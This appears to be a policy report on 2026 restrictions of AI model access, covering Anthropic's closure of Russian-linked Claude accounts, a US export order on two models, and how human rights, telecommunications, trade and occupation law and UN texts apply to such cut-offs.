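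On 8 October 2026 Anthropic published a revised usage policy that took effect on 12 November. The company had already banned Russian companies the previous year, as Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out, but Russian media treated the revision as a new ban. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) said that organizations under Russian control would lose Claude from 12 November, whether they used the chatbot, the developer interface or a cloud platform. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of the changes were meant to clarify existing rules.

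Enforcement seems to have changed before the policy did. Russians began reporting closed accounts on 1 October, six weeks before the new policy took effect, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). In its emails, Anthropic referred to suspicious signals that pointed to a breach of its rules. Those affected included Roman Maresov, who runs e-commerce at Yandex, and a user who had been paying $200 a month for more than a year.

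### Whether a Russian passport was enough

By the end of October, some users said Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) found such complaints on Reddit, X and Telegram. One came from a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic said it used identity checks for security and compliance but did not confirm that nationality had caused the closures.

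If Anthropic did exclude people for holding a Russian passport, it went further than its published tests of location and ownership. But location could also explain the exclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that an identity check can follow a visit to Claude from an unsupported region. Someone with a Russian passport who lives in Auckland might open Claude while visiting family in Kazan, be asked for identification and then lose the account. That person would blame the passport, though the visit could have been the cause.

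Some Chinese users said they had lost their Claude accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude. This suggests there was no blanket ban on Chinese citizens, but people who pass a check rarely post about it, so the complaints don't indicate how often showing a passport led to a closure.

The reasons for the October enforcement are also uncertain. American complaints about distillation mostly concern Chinese developers and don't fully explain why Anthropic would pursue Russian subscribers. Propaganda may be a better explanation. Anthropic said in its policy update that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. OpenAI had closed accounts linked to Russian influence campaigns as recently as August.

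OpenAI was also tightening access, more than two years after it closed its developer interface to unsupported countries. From 20 November, it was to screen outside services that give their users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The rule most directly affects relay services, which sell this kind of access.

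### The estimate that 90% of Russian accounts were affected

On 30 November the state news agency TASS reported that the restrictions might have affected up to 90% of active Claude accounts in Russia. The figure came from MWS AI, a Russian AI company that could gain customers if businesses gave up Claude. Аль-Юсифи (2026) says in *До 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с блокировкой аккаунтов* that MWS AI based the figure on information from others in the industry, social media posts and a survey of paying users.

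These methods probably exaggerate the share, because people who lose an account complain, while those who keep one have good reason to stay quiet. MWS AI also could not count Russian accounts directly, since their owners generally have to appear to be outside Russia. Only Anthropic could make a reasonable estimate, and even that would miss users who had successfully hidden their location.

Life.ru's *Claude закрывает двери* (2026) shows that the estimate also covers different kinds of restrictions, from a request to confirm one's identity to a complete block. By the next day, CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026) reported that up to 90% of Russian accounts had lost access. If Anthropic restricted 900 of 1,000 Russian accounts but half of their owners passed an identity check, 550 people would still have Claude, and the loss would be 45%. If almost all of those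 owners had only Russian documents and Anthropic rejected them, the loss would be close to 90%.

It is safe to say that many Russians lost accounts in the autumn, but the claim that nine in ten did is unconfirmed. Experts quoted by TASS expected the restrictions to speed up Russian businesses' move to Chinese models, but nobody has published a count of how many switched.

### How the measures compare

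| Measure | Speed | Reach | Precision | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's AI law | Under four months from proposal to passage, with a transition until 2032 | Potentially state systems and regulated industries | Depends on later government rules | New rules or a new law |
| US export directive | Hours | All users of two models worldwide | Meant for foreigners, but Americans lost access too | One letter after 18 days |
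| ChatGPT failure in Russia | Unclear | At least 27 regions | One site, while openai.com still worked | Some hours |
| Anthropic's account checks | Weeks | People and firms linked to excluded countries, wherever they are | Disputed | Probably account by account |
| Chinese pressure on relays | Months | Operators and customers in China | Low, since relays are hard to find and separate | Operators can open new servers |

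The June order took effect quickly because the government had to deal with only one company, which could switch off its own servers. VPNs could not bypass the order because the models were not running for anyone. An open-weight model would have been much harder to withdraw.

If the September failure was deliberate, it was the most precise restriction. It affected one site name and ended within hours. But a VPN would probably have got round it, and it couldn't have affected Russians who were abroad. Anthropic's checks could apply to them even in New Zealand. These checks are slower because the company has to find the accounts, and the users it most wants to exclude are often the hardest to identify.

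Lifting a restriction doesn't necessarily undo its effects. Customers could return to Fable the day it came back, though some may have decided not to depend on a single American model again. A Russian company that rebuilt its software around Qwen because Anthropic closed its account would have to pay to rebuild it again to switch back, with little reason to trust that the new account would last.

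Switching to Qwen also leaves the company exposed to decisions in Beijing. Russia's new law lets developers build national models from foreign open-source ones, which helped because no Russian model met the original criteria. If China stops publishing its best models, Russian developers can keep the versions they already have but will have to improve them without newer releases of those models.

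## International rules on cutting off AI services

No international agreement gives a person or a country a right to use a foreign AI model. If China stopped publishing its best models, Russian developers who had built on them would have no treaty to invoke. Older treaties on speech, telecommunications, trade and war cover parts of the problem, but they mostly restrain governments that block foreign services and do much less to restrain a government that stops its own companies from supplying services abroad.

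### The right to receive information

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most countries have joined, protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers". A government can restrict this freedom only under a law clear enough for people to follow and for certain purposes, such as national security, public order or protecting other people's rights. The restriction must also be necessary. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets this to mean that the restriction must also be proportionate, so a government must choose the least intrusive measure that would work. In 2011 the committee said that restrictions should generally target particular content, and that generic bans on certain sites or systems are incompatible with the treaty.

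The committee does not appear to have decided a case about a blocked chatbot. But the article covers any medium and protects the user's right to receive information, so a claim wouldn't depend on whether a machine can have a right to free speech. Users in China could argue that blocking ChatGPT does more than remove one source, because the domestic chatbots they use instead refuse many political questions.

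Iran joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1975. Its government justified the 2026 shutdowns by citing enemies and cyberattacks, and the covenant does allow restrictions for security. But the government left officers and diplomats online, so it would struggle to show that cutting off almost everyone else was the least intrusive measure.

The block on Llama's site in Russia was probably accidental. An accidental block can fail at the first step because no law authorizes it. In *Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia after a site became unreachable because it shared an IP address with a banned one. Russians can no longer bring new cases to the court because it has no jurisdiction over Russia's actions after September 2022.

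China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but never ratified it, so Article 19, which protects the right to seek and receive information, doesn't bind the government when it filters the internet on the mainland. The covenant does apply in Hong Kong, where the filter doesn't operate but OpenAI itself refuses users. OpenAI isn't breaking the covenant by doing so, because it binds only governments.

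The United States is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but has long maintained that it protects only people on American territory. On that reading, a Canadian in Seattle might have been able to use the covenant to challenge the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, but a German in Berlin could not. The Human Rights Committee says the covenant also protects people abroad who are under a government's power or effective control. Even on this broader reading, it would be hard to argue that cutting off a user in Berlin from an AI model puts that person under US control.

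Many governments ignore Article 19. *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson, 2023) found that 41 of the 70 governments it covered had blocked websites with content that human rights law should protect. The committee can hear individual complaints only against countries that have accepted its procedure. Russia has, but Iran, China and the United States have not. National courts sometimes do more. According to the same report, India's Supreme Court ordered the government to explain how it decides when to restrict the internet to prevent cheating in school exams.

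### The telecommunications treaty

Governments that want control over their own networks get much more support from the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates telephone, radio and satellite links. Article 34 lets a member cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. Article 35 lets it suspend international service altogether if it immediately notifies the other members through the ITU's secretary-general.

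There is a good argument for letting governments cut off AI services. A government is responsible for order at home, and using its control of domestic networks may be the only way to enforce its laws against a foreign company with no local office. Democracies face this problem too. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, but DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it.

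Article 34 gave Iran wide discretion to cut connections in 2026. Iran also had to notify the other members of any general suspension, and it is unclear whether it did. The constitution sets no penalty for failing to notify them. Iran must also respect the covenant, and permission under one treaty doesn't excuse a breach of the other.

In 2023 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board also sided with Iran, which had complained that Starlink, a service that bypasses the country's networks, was operating there without a licence. So when Iran's government cuts people off and they use a Starlink terminal to reach a foreign chatbot, the telecommunications rules favour the government.

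None of these articles would have helped foreign users of Fable and Mythos in June, because the American order required one company to stop serving those users and left every network running.

### Trade rules and their security exceptions

Under the World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services, each member lists the service sectors it agrees to open to foreign companies. If a country has listed a sector without limits, it can't simply ban foreign companies from supplying that service over the internet. Antigua and Barbuda established this in 2005 in a case against the United States over foreign gambling sites.

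Nobody appears to have brought a World Trade Organization (WTO) case over a chatbot. To challenge China's block on ChatGPT, the United States would first have to show that chatbots fall under a category that China listed in its commitments when it joined the WTO in 2001, such as data processing. WTO judges have read old categories broadly. In 2009 they decided that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings covered music sold online, although China said it had meant only physical products.

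China could then invoke the exception for public morals and public order. In the gambling case, the United States showed that its ban served public morals but still lost on one point, because it seemed to let American companies take remote bets on horse races while shutting out foreign ones. China might face a similar objection, since Doubao and DeepSeek can operate in China and ChatGPT can't. It could answer that its registration rules apply to every chatbot, foreign or domestic. The agreement also has an exception for protecting personal data, which Italy and Germany could cite for their actions against DeepSeek.

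A separate exception covers action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in cases including war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel interpreted the same wording in the agreement on goods, in a dispute over Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. The panel decided that judges could check whether an emergency existed and whether the measures plausibly related to it, and ruled for Russia. The United States maintains that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies. A losing government can stall a ruling by appealing, because since December 2019 the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases.

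International trade rules mostly protect foreign companies that want to sell into a country. The agreement on goods generally prohibits export bans, subject to exceptions, but the agreement on services has no equivalent rule. European customers who lost access to Fable therefore had little to rely on in trade law, even before the US government invoked national security.

The argument for letting a supplier's government act this way is that the product can be dangerous and the response may need to be fast. Mythos can find software flaws that attackers could exploit. If someone discovers a way around its safeguards, waiting for an international panel would give them months to use it. Governments have long controlled exports of such tools, and many coordinate their control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on arms and dual-use technology. Greenberg Traurig describes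 the June order as the first known case of the United States using export controls on a particular frontier model.

The same speed makes mistakes likely, and customers abroad had no tribunal in which to test Washington's account of the danger against Anthropic's.

Some trade agreements also protect the movement of data. Members of the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade pact that includes Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, must let businesses send data across borders. They may restrict transfers only to serve a legitimate public policy, and no more than that policy requires. The rule could protect a Canadian company whose software sends customers' questions from Japan to a model in Canada. China, Russia, Iran and the United States are not members.

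### Occupied territory

An occupying army has duties towards the people it controls, even if its government claims to have annexed their land. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, it must restore public order as far as possible and respect existing local laws "unless absolutely prevented". It may seize communications equipment, even from private companies, but must return it and pay compensation when peace comes. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 lets it impose new rules that are essential for its security or orderly government.

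Russia could have defended the first rerouting of Kherson's internet as restoring a failed service. That defence is weaker for the second rerouting if, as one owner said, soldiers forced providers to switch at gunpoint. Blocking Ukrainian news sites replaced Ukrainian law with Russian practice, and Russia would have to show why its security required this. The ban on Google's search engine in occupied Donetsk and Luhansk is even harder to defend, because Google stayed available in Russia.

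The Fourth Geneva Convention entitles people under occupation to exchange personal news with their families. That could support a claim to a working phone line or messaging app, but not to a chatbot. For that, a resident would have to rely on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which still applies under occupation according to the International Court of Justice. A refusal by OpenAI or Anthropic to provide service is a separate matter, since the occupier didn't order it.

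### What UN members have promised about AI

The UN General Assembly dealt directly with AI in two resolutions in 2024, which aren't legally binding and exclude military uses. The United States led the first, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March. In it, the Assembly asks members to help developing countries gain "inclusive and equitable access" to the benefits of AI, and to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so a supplier who doesn't agree has no duty to supply anything.

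China led the other resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), adopted on 1 July. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, China's ambassador argued that planned American limits on investment in Chinese AI went against this aim. The same objection could apply to China's block on ChatGPT.

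That September, UN members adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, in which they promise to "refrain from Internet shutdowns and measures that target Internet access". They also commit to developing open AI models and to avoiding information restrictions that break international law. These are the clearest promises about the network in any of the UN texts, but they are political. One draft tied the shutdown clause to the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality, but negotiators removed that wording. The digital rights group Access Now had criticized a draft for setting no consequences for governments that shut down the internet, and Iran's shutdowns in 2025 and 2026 support that criticism.

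### The Global Dialogue of July 2026

The UN held its first annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the US government lifted its order on Fable and Mythos. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Their mandate included helping developing countries get access to AI applications, according to UN Web TV's *Bridging AI divides*.

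*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a comparison of the written statements by three lawyers, concludes that universal access to AI was the only shared theme that could lead to real commitments. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their approach on human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries that spoke jointly with China, didn't mention human rights. Uruguay delivered both its own statement and the bloc's. The co-chairs' summary, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (UN ODET), still lists respect for human rights among the points of agreement.

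Governments also meant different things by "access". The Group of 77 (2026) wanted the computing power, data and skills to build and adapt AI, and asked for respect for each country's sovereignty. A country could receive all of that and still block foreign chatbots. While preparing for the meeting, the group had proposed discussing "unilateral coercive measures", a common diplomatic term for sanctions, but it left them out of its July statement.

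China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). This is an effective criticism of American export controls, and many smaller countries have reason to share it. But the right belongs to governments, so it doesn't help a person in Shanghai who would choose ChatGPT.

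The United States, whose companies run many of the most capable AI models, has opposed international AI governance. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the US was the only country to push back when the UN launched the Dialogue in 2025. In February 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The US is thus the country least willing to negotiate common rules on who can use AI models.

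Other governments kept pushing for international action on AI in September. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI, and that South Korea's president proposed a global AI hub so that no country would miss the basic benefits. The next meeting is scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

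### How Europe tried to regain access

When Fable and Mythos went offline in June 2026, European governments took the matter to the White House rather than to a court or the UN. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes the EU negotiating with the American government because Anthropic had no power to restore the service.

Britain had asked for an exemption and been told there was "zero chance". Days before the order, Anthropic was discussing access to Mythos for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But The Next Web lists ENISA, along with NATO, among the bodies that lost access, so it is unclear whether ENISA had already started using the model.

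European businesses had even less influence than their governments. *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, 2026) describes how they learned that another government could cut off a tool they used every day, without warning or appeal. Anthropic reportedly had more than 300,000 business customers, and its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. The company therefore had a strong reason to want the order lifted, but it had no power to lift it.

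At the G7 summit in France that month, leaders discussed access to American models for "trusted partners", while China's top diplomat proposed a global organization for AI cooperation (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met President Trump at the summit, and Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a national security threat. Washington lifted the order for every country at once on 30 June. The European talks, the meeting with Trump or Anthropic's promises on security may have helped. No European government is known to have received a guarantee against another order.

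A "trusted partner" system would give allies more certainty, but Washington could still withdraw their access at its discretion. Countries outside the group would have more reason to rely on Chinese models, though Beijing was also considering limits on exporting them.

### Testing models and reporting failures

Shared safety rules require someone to check whether a model meets them, and testers can't do that if they can't reach the model. At the Dialogue, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying them, according to a United Nations transcript. The American-led resolution of 2024 also encourages testing methods that work across countries.

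Researchers abroad can test Chinese models more easily than researchers in China can test Claude. Researchers abroad have tested DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao through their public websites, and anyone can download DeepSeek's R1 and examine it offline. To test Claude, a laboratory in Beijing needs Anthropic's permission or a relay service, and with a relay it can't be sure which model is answering.

Europe's loss of Mythos shows that allies can lose access too, although no published account identifies a safety test that the 18-day gap delayed. An American order restricting access could also conflict directly with EU law. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them to do so. If it had demanded access to Fable in mid-June, Anthropic could not have let the Commission's European staff use the model without breaking the American order.

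There is no worldwide duty to report AI failures to other countries. Under the AI Act, companies must notify the Commission of serious incidents involving the most capable models, while Chinese providers report illegal output to Chinese authorities. The UN resolution only encourages ways for users and outsiders to report flaws. The European Union's Geneva statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), cites recent events as a reason for timely information-sharing across borders. It doesn't name the June order, but that dispute is a good example, because foreign governments whose agencies had used Mythos had no right to see the evidence of the jailbreak.

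Company geoblocks may also discourage users from reporting flaws. A programmer in Russia who uses Claude through a relay and finds a dangerous flaw would have to admit to breaking Anthropic's rules in order to report it. This is conjecture, since nobody has measured how many reports companies lose this way.

Unequal access could also weaken support for safety rules. In September, Pakistan backed calls to pace the development of frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix report. A government that can't use the best models may suspect that safety is an excuse for keeping it behind. So far, no country is known to have rejected a safety rule for that reason.

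It is also uncertain whether people who lose a foreign model move to a less tested one. Nobody has counted how many of the Russian businesses that lost Claude accounts did so. Birchall cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 46% of British organizations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in home markets, but 43% said cost and performance mattered more to them than sovereignty.

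A replacement model may also have passed many tests, but for different dangers. China's national standard emphasizes political content, so a good result under it is weak evidence that a model won't help someone break into a computer. The risk is easier to see when someone downloads a model and runs it at home, because it runs without the hosted service's filters. The developer will probably never find out if that copy gives dangerous advice.
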